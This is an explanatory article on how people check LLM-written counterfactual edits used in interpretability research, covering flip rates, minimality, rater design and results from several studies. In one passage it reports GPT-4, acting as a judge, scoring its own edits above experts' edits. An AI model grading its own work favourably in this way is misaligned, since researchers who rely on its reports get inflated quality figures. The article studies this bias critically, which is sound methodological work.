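# Human validation of LLM-generated counterfactual edits used in interpretability

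## What a counterfactual edit is and what people check in it

A counterfactual edit is a rewrite of a text, meant to change one chosen property, called the target concept, and leave the rest as it was. The target concept might be the applicant's gender in a CV, a symptom in a post on a medical forum, or the verdict on the service in a restaurant review. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how machine-learning models arrive at their outputs, run a model on the original and edited texts and attribute the difference in its behaviour to the change in the target concept.

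People can write these edits by hand, as crowdworkers did for CEBaB, a benchmark of restaurant reviews, but this is slow and costs money. A large language model (LLM) can write them quickly. *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) found that LLM edits gave effect estimates closer to those from human-written edits than similar existing reviews did. But nobody has read the LLM's edits, and one that missed its aim still produces an estimate, from which the failure can't be detected. Researchers therefore ask people to check a sample.

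### The pipeline

The researcher picks a text and a target concept. An LLM receives the text with an instruction to give the concept a new value, and often with a list of other concepts to hold fixed. The researcher then runs the studied model on both versions and subtracts. If $x$ is the original text, $x'$ the edited text and $f$ the quantity under study, then

$$\text{concept effect} = f(x') - f(x).$$

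*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) defined this difference for a single pair of texts. Averaging it over many pairs estimates the concept's general effect. *MindCraft* (2025) gives a very simple example, replacing "great" with "terrible" in a four-word film review and comparing the predictions. Most texts need more extensive rewriting because an opinion, such as one about service, may run through several sentences.

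The edits do not depend on the model being studied, so a researcher can check a set once and reuse it with other models, though any faults in the set carry over. Gat and colleagues used the approach to explain five different models.

Raters can't judge whether an edit changed too much until they know which effect the researcher wants to measure, because that determines what the edit should leave unchanged. In the CV data constructed for *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), for example, gender influences the hiring label only through things like education and work experience. A researcher measuring the total effect of gender has to let those change along with it, while one measuring only the direct effect holds them fixed.

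### What the studied quantity can be

$f$ is often an output, such as the probability that a classifier assigns to "positive", but it can also be something inside the model. Each layer of a language model represents a text as a long list of numbers, called activations, and researchers have several ways of looking for a concept in them.

A probe is a small separate model that predicts a property from the activations at one place in the network. To build a probe for service, a researcher collects reviews already labeled as good or bad on service, records the network's activations on them, and trains the probe to predict the label. The probe's score on a new review can then serve as $f$. A probe that works shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, which is one reason to study how an edit changes both the score and the model's output.

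A concept direction is a line through the space of activations along which the concept varies. The common recipe, as *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives it, is to subtract one average from another:

$$v = \mathbb{E}[h_{\text{positive}}] - \mathbb{E}[h_{\text{negative}}],$$

where $h$ stands for the activations. The quantity $f$ is then how far a text's activations extend along $v$. Counterfactual edits can also supply the texts from which a researcher computes $v$, and this makes their quality matter more. With matched pairs, the difference between the two averages equals the average of the differences within pairs, so $v$ is itself an average concept effect. Whatever else the edits change on average goes into it too. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, raise this concern about directions for abstention (a model's withholding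 of an answer), and to limit the problem they build each pair from a shared template in which only certain phrases differ. If an LLM tends to make reviews longer and angrier whenever it makes the service bad, the resulting "service direction" is partly a direction for length and anger.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses activations as a longer list of features, nearly all of them inactive for any given text. In the notation of *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026), an encoder turns the activations $a$ into features $z$ and a decoder turns them back:

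$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}a + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}.$$

A penalty during training keeps the number of active features small. Here $f$ is the activation of one feature. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to something a person can name, and they can test the name with LLM-written texts. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), an LLM proposes a surface pattern that a supposed "reasoning" feature might detect, then writes texts that have the pattern but no reasoning. If the feature activates on them, its name is in doubt. This test is valid only if the texts contain no reasoning, so someone has to read them to check.

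### One review, edited four ways

The table shows four attempts to edit an invented review: "The pasta was excellent and the room was quiet. Our waiter was friendly and quick." The edit should change the target concept, the verdict on the service, from good to bad. The studied model gives the original a probability of 0.95 of being positive overall. This probability and those in the table are also invented.

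| Result of the edit | Edited text | $f(x')$ | Concept effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | The pasta was excellent and the room was quiet. Our waiter was rude and slow. | 0.70 | −0.25 |
| Service still sounds good | The pasta was excellent and the room was quiet. Our waiter was busy but still friendly and quick. | 0.93 | −0.02 |
| Food turns bad as well | The pasta was cold and the room was quiet. Our waiter was rude and slow. | 0.15 | −0.80 |
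| Reads like no real review | The pasta was excellent and the room was quiet. The waiter aspect was of negative service quality. | 0.85 | −0.10 |

The edit with the busy waiter never made the service bad, so it did not test how much the model takes service into account. The researcher would still conclude from it that the model hardly does. If $f$ were a sparse autoencoder feature that tracks service, she might discard it because it did not respond to the edit.

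The cold pasta edit leads to the opposite mistake. The drop of 0.80 comes from changing both the food and the service, so attributing all of it to the service makes the model look far more sensitive to service than it is. A concept direction built from many such edits would represent general displeasure.

The problem with the "negative service quality" version is harder to catch. A rater asked only whether the service was bad and the food was unchanged would pass it. But diners don't write like that, and the model may be reacting to the odd phrasing, so −0.10 is not a reliable measure of how it responds to complaints about service in real reviews. The odd wording makes the effect look too small in this example, but it could just as easily make an effect look too large.

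These failures correspond to three properties that raters check: label flip (did the target concept change as intended?), minimality (how little did the edit change?) and naturalness (does the result read like text from the setting under study?). A single edit can fail on more than one. In a toy example from Gat and colleagues, an edit that should have made a rude waiter friendly left him rude and deleted the praise for the decor.

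### Label flip and prediction flip

A label flip is a change in the text's true label, as people judge it. A prediction flip is a change in the label that a model assigns, regardless of how people would label the text. Toker and colleagues distinguish a textual counterfactual, which is the new text, from a prediction counterfactual, which is the studied model's output on that text. Other authors use "counterfactual" alone to mean a text that flips a model's prediction. *CoCoGEC* (2026), on grammatical error correction, starts from a similar definition of a counterfactual as a minimal change to the input that leads a model to predict a different class.

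That definition suits an edit made to explain a decision. Suppose that replacing "quick" with "prompt" turned a classifier's verdict on our review from positive to negative. Readers would give both versions the same label, but the edit would still show that the classifier's verdict depends on the choice between those two words. Running the model shows whether such an edit worked. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) judges edits to prompts this way, by how much they change the rate of some behaviour. In one of its cases, renaming a function's parameters from max and min to a and b changed whether a model misstated the function's range. People have no true label to confirm here, but they could still check that the edit did only what its description claims.

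An edit that serves as a known change in the input must first flip the label, and the finding is then whether the model's prediction flips too. In CEBaB, people's overall ratings fell by 0.98 stars on average when the service went from good to bad, while the ratings predicted by a classifier built on the language model BERT fell by 1.42. This suggests that the classifier gives service more weight than people do. The comparison makes sense only because people had confirmed what the edits changed. A researcher who kept only the edits that flipped the classifier's prediction would have found a large effect with any classifier, because she would have selected for it.

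It also matters which label has to flip. One pair of CEBaB texts describes the same jazz brunch, once with great service and once with horrid service, and the majority overall rating is five stars for the first and four for the second. The service label flips from positive to negative, but the second review is still favourable overall, so a rater asked whether "the sentiment" changed might reasonably answer no.

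### The parts of an audit

An audit of edits consists of a sample, a question, the raters, a rule for combining their answers, and a policy for the edits they reject. Audits of LLM-assigned labels have the same parts, so some of the designs below come from those audits.

The validation sample has to represent all the edits the study uses. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew 140 items at random across the ten models that wrote the texts. *Not What, But How* (2026) had 150 items checked for each LLM judge, stratified by country and question type, but all the items came from one model's responses, so they provide less evidence of how the judges perform on other models' responses. For *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), annotators assessed 92 counterfactual versions of only 10 research papers. A paper that is hard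 to edit once is probably hard to edit again, so the 92 versions provide less information than 92 unrelated items would.

A failure rate depends on how the question is worded and what counts as a failure, so the criterion needs to be stated beside it. In *Not What, But How*, raters saw the LLM's label and marked it correct or incorrect, which is quick but may bias them towards agreement. In *Causal Bias Detection*, the human annotator assigned a value independently from the text or marked the text inconclusive. The LLM agreed with the human on 96.4% of the conclusive items, but counting the 4.9% of all items that were inconclusive as misses lowers the figure to about 92%. When correctness and plausibility are judged separately, the two rates don't show how many edits passed both checks. The annotators of the research papers judged 88% of the edits correct and 91.3% plausible, so the share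 that passed both could be anywhere from about 79% to 88%, depending on how the failures overlap.

Some questions are about the two texts together. Toker and colleagues asked raters how likely it was that the same person had written both, in parallel worlds where the concept had different values. The average rating was 4.44 out of 5.

Raters should have no stake in the result and no hint of the answer the researcher expects. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026), which validates an editing model among other LLM components, used eight research assistants who had neither designed the prompts nor analysed the results. Two of them annotated each item independently, without seeing its experimental condition or the output of the LLM being validated.

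When several people judge the same item, researchers have to combine their answers into one verdict. Abraham and colleagues had five crowdworkers label each text and accepted a label if at least three chose it. *Not What, But How* had its two annotators meet afterwards to settle disagreements. Adding raters helps in some ways but not others. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, reanalysed human judgments on 348 pairs of English sentences, each pair meant to differ in one point of grammar. A single judge agreed with the majority of the remaining judges on 86.9% of the pairs, and a panel of five did so on 93.4%. The panel also raised fewer false alarms, since 32% of the pairs it flagged were bad, against 16% for the single judge. But it was no better at finding the bad pairs, catching 44% of them against the single judge's 47%. These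 last figures are rough because only 19 pairs were bad by the full count.

Researchers usually drop edits that fail a check, which can change what the study measures. Itai and colleagues filtered their pairs with mechanical rules and then with the LLM that had written them. They kept 1,199 of 1,200 pairs about ambiguous questions, but only 767 of 1,000 about fictional entities and 377 of 500 about harmful instructions. If the discarded harmful instructions were the ones hardest to turn into harmless requests, the resulting direction describes the easier ones. In *CEBaB*, when raters reached no majority on a text, the whole group of reviews edited from the same original went into the training data and stayed out of the test set. *RARE* (2026) has an LLM rephrase factual queries and regenerates invalid versions until each record has five valid ones. This keeps every record in the data, but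 the validity rules are mechanical and would pass a clumsy rephrasing.

When Tang and Qu removed the sentence pairs that an LLM validator had flagged, the accuracy of ten language models on the remaining pairs rose by 5.6 points, whereas removing the same number of pairs at random left it unchanged. For counterfactual edits, the equivalent precaution is to report how many edits the raters rejected and from which kinds of text, and to compute the concept effect with and without the rejected edits.

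## Label flip: whether the edit changed what it was meant to change

An LLM asked to edit a review so that the service is bad instead of good may produce one in which the service is neither. Some published studies count that edit as a successful flip and others count it as a failure, so two studies can report different flip rates for the same edits.

### Strict and soft flip rates

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *DISCO*, defined both rates. The strict flip rate is the share of edits that now have the target label. The soft flip rate is the share that no longer have the original label. For $K$ edits, let $y_k$ be the original label of text $k$, $t_k$ the target label, and $h_k$ the label that people give the edited text. Then

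$$\text{strict} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}[h_k = t_k], \qquad \text{soft} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}[h_k \neq y_k],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an LLM is asked to edit ten reviews that praise the service so that each describes bad service. Raters label the service as bad in six of the edited reviews, neutral in three ("Our waiter took the order and brought the food") and good in one. The strict rate, which counts only edits that reached the target label, is 60%. The soft rate, which counts every edit that lost the original label, is 90%. If good and bad were the only labels, the two rates would be equal, because any review that stopped being good would be bad.

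A researcher who wants to measure the effect of changing service from good to bad needs the strict rate. The three neutral reviews only go from good to neutral, so including them will usually make the average concept effect look too small. The soft rate is enough for a narrower question, such as whether a sparse autoencoder feature for good service stops activating when the review no longer describes good service.

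Careless rating can also raise the soft rate. A rater who picked uniformly at random among $L$ labels would produce a soft rate of about $1 - 1/L$, which is 67% for three labels and 75% for four, but a strict rate of only $1/L$, or 33% and 25%. A soft rate of 75% on a four-label task could therefore come from fairly good edits or from raters who chose labels at random.

### Choosing a label or confirming one

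A researcher can ask raters for the label in two ways. In blind labelling, the rater reads the edited text and picks a label from the list of possible ones, without knowing the intended label. In confirmatory labelling, the rater sees the intended label and says whether the text has it.

Asking raters to confirm the target label pushes their answers towards yes because the question tells them what evidence to look for. A rater asked whether the service is bad in "Our waiter was busy but still friendly and quick" may focus on "busy", while a rater choosing the label freely would probably say good. Answering no also implies that somebody made a mistake, so many raters will say yes when the text is borderline. If a share $p$ of the edits flipped the label, and raters accept all of those plus a share $a$ of the failures, the reported flip rate is $p + a(1-p)$. With $p$ at 70% and $a$ at one third,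 the reported rate is 80%. Raters who aren't told the target label also make mistakes, but the question doesn't push those mistakes towards that label.

Blind labels also show whether a failed edit left the label unchanged or changed it to the wrong one, so the researcher can compute both flip rates from them. The researcher can't tell from a "no" to the confirmation question whether the service stayed good or became neutral.

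Seeing the original text can sway a rater's label, since a lukewarm review looks negative next to a glowing one. Chen and colleagues showed their raters only the new text for this reason. Raters need both versions to judge whether anything else changed, so it makes sense to collect the label first and then show them the original.

### Edits by models from 2022 and 2023

Chen and colleagues worked on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither, which is labeled "neutral". They had GPT-3 rewrite one phrase of the premise at a time to try to change the pair's label. They then discarded rewrites that looked faulty or didn't shift the prediction of a second model trained for the task.

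Three crowdworkers labelled each of 510 randomly sampled pairs, and the majority label counted. The strict flip rate was 83.14% and the soft rate 93.33%, compared with 82.55% and 88.24% for human-written edits. The difference in strict rates is too small to favour GPT-3, since sampling error alone is about 1.7 points with 510 pairs. GPT-3's success rate before filtering was presumably lower, because the filter removed many of its failures.

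These raters judged that about one in six hand-written edits missed the target label. Some of those edits were probably sound, and the raters disagreed with the editor. A researcher who finds that 83% of an LLM's edits succeeded shouldn't assume that human editors would have reached 100%.

In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) found far more failures in edits to sexist and hateful posts. For each task, they took 100 edits from each of three generators: Polyjuice (built on GPT-2), Flan-T5 and ChatGPT. Two authors labelled every edit without seeing the original and settled their disagreements by discussion. They judged that 57% of the sexism edits and 70% of the hate speech edits failed to flip the label. ChatGPT's failure rates were 14% and 42%, which implies combined rates of about 79% and 84% for the other two generators. Polyjuice was at a disadvantage because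 it doesn't aim for a particular label.

Hiding the originals did not fully blind these raters, who as authors knew that all the sexism edits were supposed to be non-sexist. Adding some unedited sexist posts as controls would make it harder to guess the right answer from the design.

The failure rates also leave out attempts that produced no edit. Polyjuice returned nothing for 553 of the 1,244 sexist posts, and Sen and colleagues excluded these along with ChatGPT's refusals and any texts that came back unchanged. Excluding them is reasonable for judging the edits a study will use, but it overstates how often an attempt produces a working edit.

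### Truth or Twist

In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) studied which language models can stand in for people when checking label flips. They had Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models edit texts from three datasets: SST2 (positive and negative film reviews), AG News (news items on four topics) and SNLI (which uses the three inference labels described above). They prompted the models with two methods, FIZLE and FLARE. In FIZLE, the model picks out key words in the text and uses them to guide the edit. In FLARE, it names hidden features of the text, finds the words tied to them and changes those words.

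Ninety native English speakers each labelled 15 edited texts. They saw the possible labels but not the original text or the target label, and they could note when more than one label fitted. When two raters disagreed, the authors chose between the two labels. Cohen's kappa was 0.55, which is moderate agreement.

Wang and colleagues counted an edit as flipped if its label differed from the original label, so they report the soft flip rate. On SNLI, this rate was 100% for every generator with both methods. The table gives the human flip rates for the other datasets, each based on 45 edits.

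| Generator | SST2, FIZLE | SST2, FLARE | AG News, FIZLE | AG News, FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 53% | 80% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 58% | 67% | 84% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67% | 51% | 62% | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | 47% | 73% | 76% | 87% |
| Llama 3 70B | 42% | 62% | 64% | 73% |

The rates range from 42 to 73% on SST2 and from 62 to 87% on AG News. Each rate is based on 45 edits, which gives a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so most of the differences between generators could be due to chance. The larger models showed no sign of doing better.

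The 90 raters that Wang and colleagues report are too few for every edit to have had two. Their abstract mentions four generators, although a version of the full results also covers Qwen2.5-7B. With two methods, three datasets and 45 edits for each combination, four generators produce 1,080 edits and five produce 1,350. Ninety people labelling 15 texts each produce 1,350 judgements, enough for two raters on only 675 edits, which is the number that five generators would produce with one of the methods. Either many edits had a single rater or more than 90 people took part. Their description of the annotation repeats the same numbers and doesn't resolve the discrepancy.

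Fifteen models then served as judges. The models that came closest to the human rates had no extra training on the dataset and were from a different family than the generator. Even the best judges differed from the human rates by an average of 22.78 points. Versions of BERT and RoBERTa trained on the dataset did poorly as judges, though they scored about 95% on ordinary AG News items.

Whether judges see more or fewer flips than people do depends on the dataset. On SNLI, they can't see more, because the human rate is 100%. On AG News, they mostly see fewer. When Llama 3 8B edited news items with FLARE, people saw a flip in 87% of them and the judges in 16 to 42%. On SST2, the judges mostly see more. People saw a flip in 58% of the FIZLE edits by Qwen2.5-14B, and the judges in 87 to 98%. A researcher therefore can't correct a judge by adding a fixed number of points. These comparisons also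 cover only overall rates, so a judge could match the human rate exactly while disagreeing with people about which edits flipped the label.

The judges may not account for the whole gap, because the human labels look odd too. The AG News rates in the table average 75%, which is what random labelling would give with four topics. The SST2 rates average 58%, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. Wang and colleagues also trained BERT classifiers on the three tasks and compared their predictions with the human labels on edited texts. The classifiers got 77 to 88% of ordinary AG News items right, but matched the human label on only 24 to 31% of the edited ones, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

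The raters can't have been guessing throughout, since that would have put kappa near zero and the SNLI rate near 67%. But 100% on SNLI is also hard to believe. Raters make occasional mistakes, so they should have given at least a few of those edits the original label, as raters in *DISCO* did for 12% of the hand-written edits. Wang and colleagues suggest that inserted keywords swayed people on SNLI. The edits may also have been too ambiguous for either people or classifiers to label reliably. Either way, the 22.78 points are better read as the difference between two imperfect measurements than as the judges' error.

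### Evidence on newer models

Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 date from 2024, and more recent models may well fail less often. Some newer studies use human raters but don't ask them whether the label changed. In *iFlip* (2026), which introduces a method that improves edits through repeated feedback, three people rated edits of ten AG News items for how completely each edit explained the model's decision, how satisfying it was and how feasible the change would be. These ratings don't show which topic a reader would assign to the edited item.

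A paper can report a "label flip rate" without anyone having checked the labels. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses the term for the share of edited questions to which a model gives a different answer, which is a prediction flip rate.

### Why edits fail

Many failed edits change only part of what determines the label. FIZLE and FLARE both direct the LLM to particular words, but when a text's label depends on several sentences, changing those words may not flip it. In *DISCO*, Chen and colleagues had GPT-3 rewrite one phrase per attempt and try every phrase in turn, because they couldn't know in advance which one would flip the label.

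Sen and colleagues blame failed label flips on edits that change too little. Polyjuice and Flan-T5 changed about two or three words on average, while ChatGPT changed about 12 in the sexism data and 15 in the hate speech data. The number of words changed can't be the whole explanation, though, because people's edits to sexist posts averaged only 2.4 words. (Earlier researchers had removed the invalid human edits, which raises the success rate of the rest.) It also matters which words change. Flan-T5 turned "Men are more willing to take risks than women" into "Men are less willing to take risks than women", which is still a stereotype. ChatGPT rewrote "I do not like female engineering teachers" to say that the speaker had no preference between female and male ones, which removed the sexism.

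The direction of the edits may help explain ChatGPT's higher failure rate on hate speech. For sexism, ChatGPT only had to make posts harmless, but half of the hate speech task was to make harmless posts hateful. ChatGPT refused some of those requests, and when it complied, it may have made the posts milder than requested. This is a guess, because Sen and colleagues don't report the human-checked failures by direction.

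Other edits leave evidence for two labels. One AG News item in *Truth or Twist* reported that Randy Johnson, a baseball pitcher, had struck out 14 batters as the Arizona Diamondbacks ended a losing streak. Llama 3 70B was supposed to change the item's label from sports to business. In the edited version, Johnson struck out 14 "deals" in 8 1/3 "quarters" and the losing streak was in the stock market, but the pitcher, the two teams and the 2-0 score remained. A DeepSeek model used as a judge first classified the result as sports, then changed its answer to business. Wang and colleagues suggest that human raters might recognise Johnson and discount the business words, or be misled by those words if they don't know who he is. Making raters choose one label hides this kind of failure, so it helps to let them say that a text fits several labels or none.

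With three labels, an edit can change the original label without producing the target one. In GPT-3's edits from entailment to contradiction, 78.5% of pairs reached the target label (the strict rate) and 97.6% changed label at all (the soft rate), so about 19% became neutral. For example, "A man is sleeping" contradicts "A man is running", but "A man is outside" is neutral because he may or may not be running. Chen and colleagues think that GPT-3 often added new detail without ruling the hypothesis out, and that the boundary between contradiction and neutral is blurred in any case. For edits from neutral to contradiction, the strict and soft rates were both 76.2%, so every failed edit stayed neutral.

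The evidence doesn't support a firm ranking of tasks by difficulty. *Truth or Twist* reports its lowest human label-flip rate on SST2 (film reviews) and a rate of 100% on SNLI (inference), even though swapping a few opinion words can reverse a review, while inference often requires a change to who did what. However, the labels behind those figures are the most doubtful. Failure is clearest for hate speech, where the best of the three generators that Sen and colleagues tested reached 42%.

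### Models that edit to change their own prediction

In studies of self-generated counterfactuals, a model edits an input to change its own prediction. Researchers then give the edited input back to the model. This tests only whether the prediction flips.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns et al., 2025) tested seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1. In one task, the models predicted from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. Their predictions flipped in 97% of cases on average when they could edit freely, but in only 36% when they had to make the smallest edit that would work. The models seem able to flip a prediction with a large edit, but they judge poorly how small an edit would be enough. An instruction to keep edits small may cause label flips to fail for a similar reason, though these experiments didn't test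 that.

Larger models may be better at writing edits that change their own predictions. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models on film reviews and inference. The prediction flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) found a less regular pattern. On everyday decisions such as whether to grant a loan, the rate was 33% for a small Llama model and 90% for a large one, but 86% and 84% for two Mistral models.

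Their experiments with school maths problems show that the target, the true label and the prediction can all differ. A Llama model correctly worked out that a box of sweets weighed 16 pounds, then had to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25. It changed one starting weight from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22. When given the new problem afresh, the model answered 26. The edit passes the soft test because the correct answer is no longer 16, but fails the strict one because it isn't 25. The prediction also flipped, from 16 to 26. On these problems, most of the models reached their target answer less than 10% of the time.

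That rate rose considerably when Dehghanighobadi and colleagues kept the earlier conversation, including its request for a particular answer, in the model's context while it solved the revised problem. The rate fell on some other tasks. A researcher who wants the model's prediction on the edited text alone therefore has to submit that text in a new conversation.

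## Minimality: whether the edit changed anything else

An edit can flip the label and still mislead, because the studied model also reacts to whatever else the edit changed. Researchers use the word "minimal" in two senses. Sometimes they mean that few words changed, which a program can count. At other times they mean that only the target concept changed, which usually takes a reader to judge. A change to any other property is an off-target change, as when an edit meant to change what a review says about the service also makes the pasta cold. Counting changed words is a poor way to find off-target changes.

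### Counting changed words

The usual count is the edit distance (or Levenshtein distance), the smallest number of words that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Long texts have more words to change, so researchers divide the count by the length of the text. Nguyen, Youssef and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals*, averaged this ratio over $N$ pairs of texts:

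$$\text{distance} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{d(x_i, x'_i)}{|x_i|},$$

where $d(x_i, x'_i)$ is the edit distance between original $i$ and its edited version, and $|x_i|$ is the length of the original. (They counted tokens, the words and pieces of words that language models process, but whole words will do for an example.)

The invented review from earlier has 15 words: "The pasta was excellent and the room was quiet. Our waiter was friendly and quick." The table gives the distance for three edits that make the service bad.

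| Edit | Words inserted, deleted or replaced | Distance | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The waiter becomes "rude and slow" | 2 | 0.13 | Service |
| The waiter becomes "rude and slow" and the pasta "cold" | 3 | 0.20 | Service and food |
| "Our waiter ignored us for half an hour, brought the wrong drinks and rolled his eyes when we complained" | 16 | 1.07 | Service |

The longest edit changes only the opinion of the service, while an edit a fifth of its size also makes the opinion of the food negative. Replacing a single word can change two concepts. Changing "excellent" to "terrible" in "Both the food and the service were excellent" gives a distance of 0.13, the same as for the valid edit at the top of the table.

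This also happens in real data. CEBaB, the restaurant benchmark by Abraham and colleagues, contains "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!", which count as a pair that differs only in ambiance. Most raters thought the ambiance was bad in the first and not mentioned in the second. But the one-word edit reversed the diner's whole verdict, and the overall rating rose from one star to five. Across the dataset, the same change in ambiance raised the rating by 0.91 stars on average.

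Distances from different studies are often not comparable. Abraham and colleagues counted characters instead of words and divided by the length of the longer text, so their distance can't exceed 1. Dividing by the longer text would lower the 1.07 in the table to 0.57. The distances Abraham and colleagues measured cluster around 0.28 and 0.77, so even human editors often rewrote much of a review to change one aspect of it.

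### Larger edits and higher flip rates

Nguyen and colleagues compared human edits with edits by six language models, all from 2023 or earlier. The tasks were to reverse the sentiment of film reviews, change the label of inference pairs (by editing either the premise or the hypothesis), and change whether a post counted as hate speech. Each model saw a similar human-written edit as an example, then had to pick out the words that determined the label, choose replacements and put them into the text.

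The flip rates in the table are prediction flip rates, because classifiers built on BERT assigned the labels.

| Editor | Film reviews: distance | Film reviews: flip rate | Hypotheses: distance | Hypotheses: flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 0.14 | 86% | 0.19 | 80% |
| Experts | 0.16 | 81% | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.16 | 80% | 0.19 | 42% |
| GPT-4 | 0.29 | 94% | 0.21 | 66% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.64 | 78% | 0.28 | 39% |
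| Llama 2 70B | 1.37 | 93% | 0.23 | 47% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.06 | 95% | 0.46 | 44% |
| Mistral 56B | 0.57 | 95% | 0.21 | 32% |

On film reviews, every model that flipped more than 90% of predictions made edits at least twice as large as the crowdworkers'. GPT-3.5's edits were as small as the experts' and flipped about as many predictions. An average distance above 1 means that some edited reviews were much longer than the originals, since swapping words one for one can hardly produce it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the models tended to write too much.

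A review packed with praise is easier for a classifier to recognise as positive, so a heavy rewrite may flip more predictions without flipping more true labels. The flip rates therefore don't show that people failed more often than GPT-4. Larger edits also didn't always flip more predictions. Llama 2 7B had the lowest flip rate on film reviews despite a distance of 0.64, and on hypotheses the crowdworkers flipped the most predictions with some of the smallest edits. On hate speech, GPT-4 changed more than the crowdworkers did (0.49 against 0.31) but flipped fewer predictions (77% against 87%).

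In film reviews, GPT-4 altered or left out potentially harmful content, such as mentions of torture or sex, though it only had to reverse the sentiment. If it does this regularly, a concept direction computed from its edits will partly be a direction for violence. In natural language inference, models sometimes changed a contradiction to an entailment by copying one sentence over the other. In one pair, the premise described a photographer and an assistant taking a picture of a couple in front of white columns, and the hypothesis described the photographer taking a picture of a dog. GPT-4 replaced the premise with the hypothesis. The new label is correct because any sentence entails itself, but the edit removed nearly everything in the original scene. Copying accounted for at most 4.3% of any model's edits.

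### GPT models as judges of edits

Nguyen and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to score edits from 1 to 4 for how well they avoided unnecessary changes. On film reviews, it gave Llama 2 70B an average of 3.05 and the crowdworkers 2.95, though the model's edits were almost ten times as large by edit distance. Across editors, the rank correlation between GPT-4's scores and the smallness of the edits was 0.18 on film reviews, 0.10 on hate speech and 0.60 on inference. These correlations are rough because they compare averages for a handful of editors. A judge that looked only at meaning would also disagree with a count of changed words, but GPT-4 gave full marks to the premise that had been replaced by a copy of the hypothesis, which was not a minimal edit in either wording or meaning.

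GPT-4 tended to score its own edits higher. Nguyen and colleagues examined 14 film reviews where GPT-4 had scored its own edit above an expert's on all three of its criteria (label, alterations and realism), and they disagreed with it on 12. They chose the reviews for this reason, so 12 out of 14 is not GPT-4's general error rate. They suspect that safety training made GPT-4 favour texts without harmful content. If so, it would have given higher scores for the same off-target change it had made when editing.

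In another test, Nguyen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 human-written edits, some with the correct label and others with a wrong one, and asked whether the label was correct. On film reviews, GPT-4 accepted only 1% of the wrong labels. On inference, it accepted 40.5% of them when the edit was to the premise and 42.1% when it was to the hypothesis. GPT-3.5 accepted 94% and 96% respectively, close to the 99% it accepted of correct labels. If 60% of a set of hypothesis edits had really flipped the label, a judge with GPT-4's error rates would report that about 74% had.

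Part of the problem is that asking LLMs to confirm a label can push them towards yes, as it does people. When GPT-4 had to choose a label for the hypothesis edits, it was right 76% of the time, so it can't have chosen any one wrong label for more than 24% of them, but it had accepted the suggested wrong label for 42%. The premise edits don't show this clearly, because GPT-4 got 41% of those wrong even when it chose freely.

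### Newer editors

Later models can make small edits when told to, but those edits may not flip the model's prediction. The models that Mayne and colleagues tested flipped far fewer of their own predictions when they had to keep their edits small. Those edits changed facts such as a person's age, so the drop may be different for reviews.

*Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to edit whole papers so that their reasoning contained a flaw. Experts judged about a fifth of the model's edits not to be minimal, even though the method confined each change to selected passages. It's not clear how today's best models would do on the film reviews, so a researcher who uses one should measure its off-target changes.

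### How raters can find off-target changes

One method is to have raters label both texts for every property that might have changed, without telling them which property the edit was meant to change. If two versions of a restaurant review should differ only in service but get different labels for food, the edit changed something it shouldn't have. The raters don't have to see the two versions side by side.

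Five crowdworkers labelled each text in CEBaB as positive, negative or unknown for food, service, ambiance and noise. The majority label for the target aspect matched the intended one in 99% of edits. That figure doesn't measure whether the other aspects stayed the same, but Abraham and colleagues counted two versions of a review as an edit pair only if their labels differed on a single aspect. A review whose food and service labels both became negative would not form a pair with its original.

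This check has two gaps. First, Abraham and colleagues describe the workers as labelling each text on each aspect, but for 15,089 texts the label counts range from 14,065 for food down to 9,541 for noise. The counts include "unknown" labels, so texts that don't mention noise can't explain the shortfall. Many texts therefore seem to have no noise label, and an accidental change in noise would go unnoticed in them. Second, the labels cover only four aspects, so they can't reveal a change in anything else. The Shorebreak pair passed because "the afternoon as a whole" is not one of the four.

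Raters can catch unlisted changes if they see both versions with the differences marked and answer an open question, such as "What else is different?" This takes longer, and they will miss some changes in a long text.

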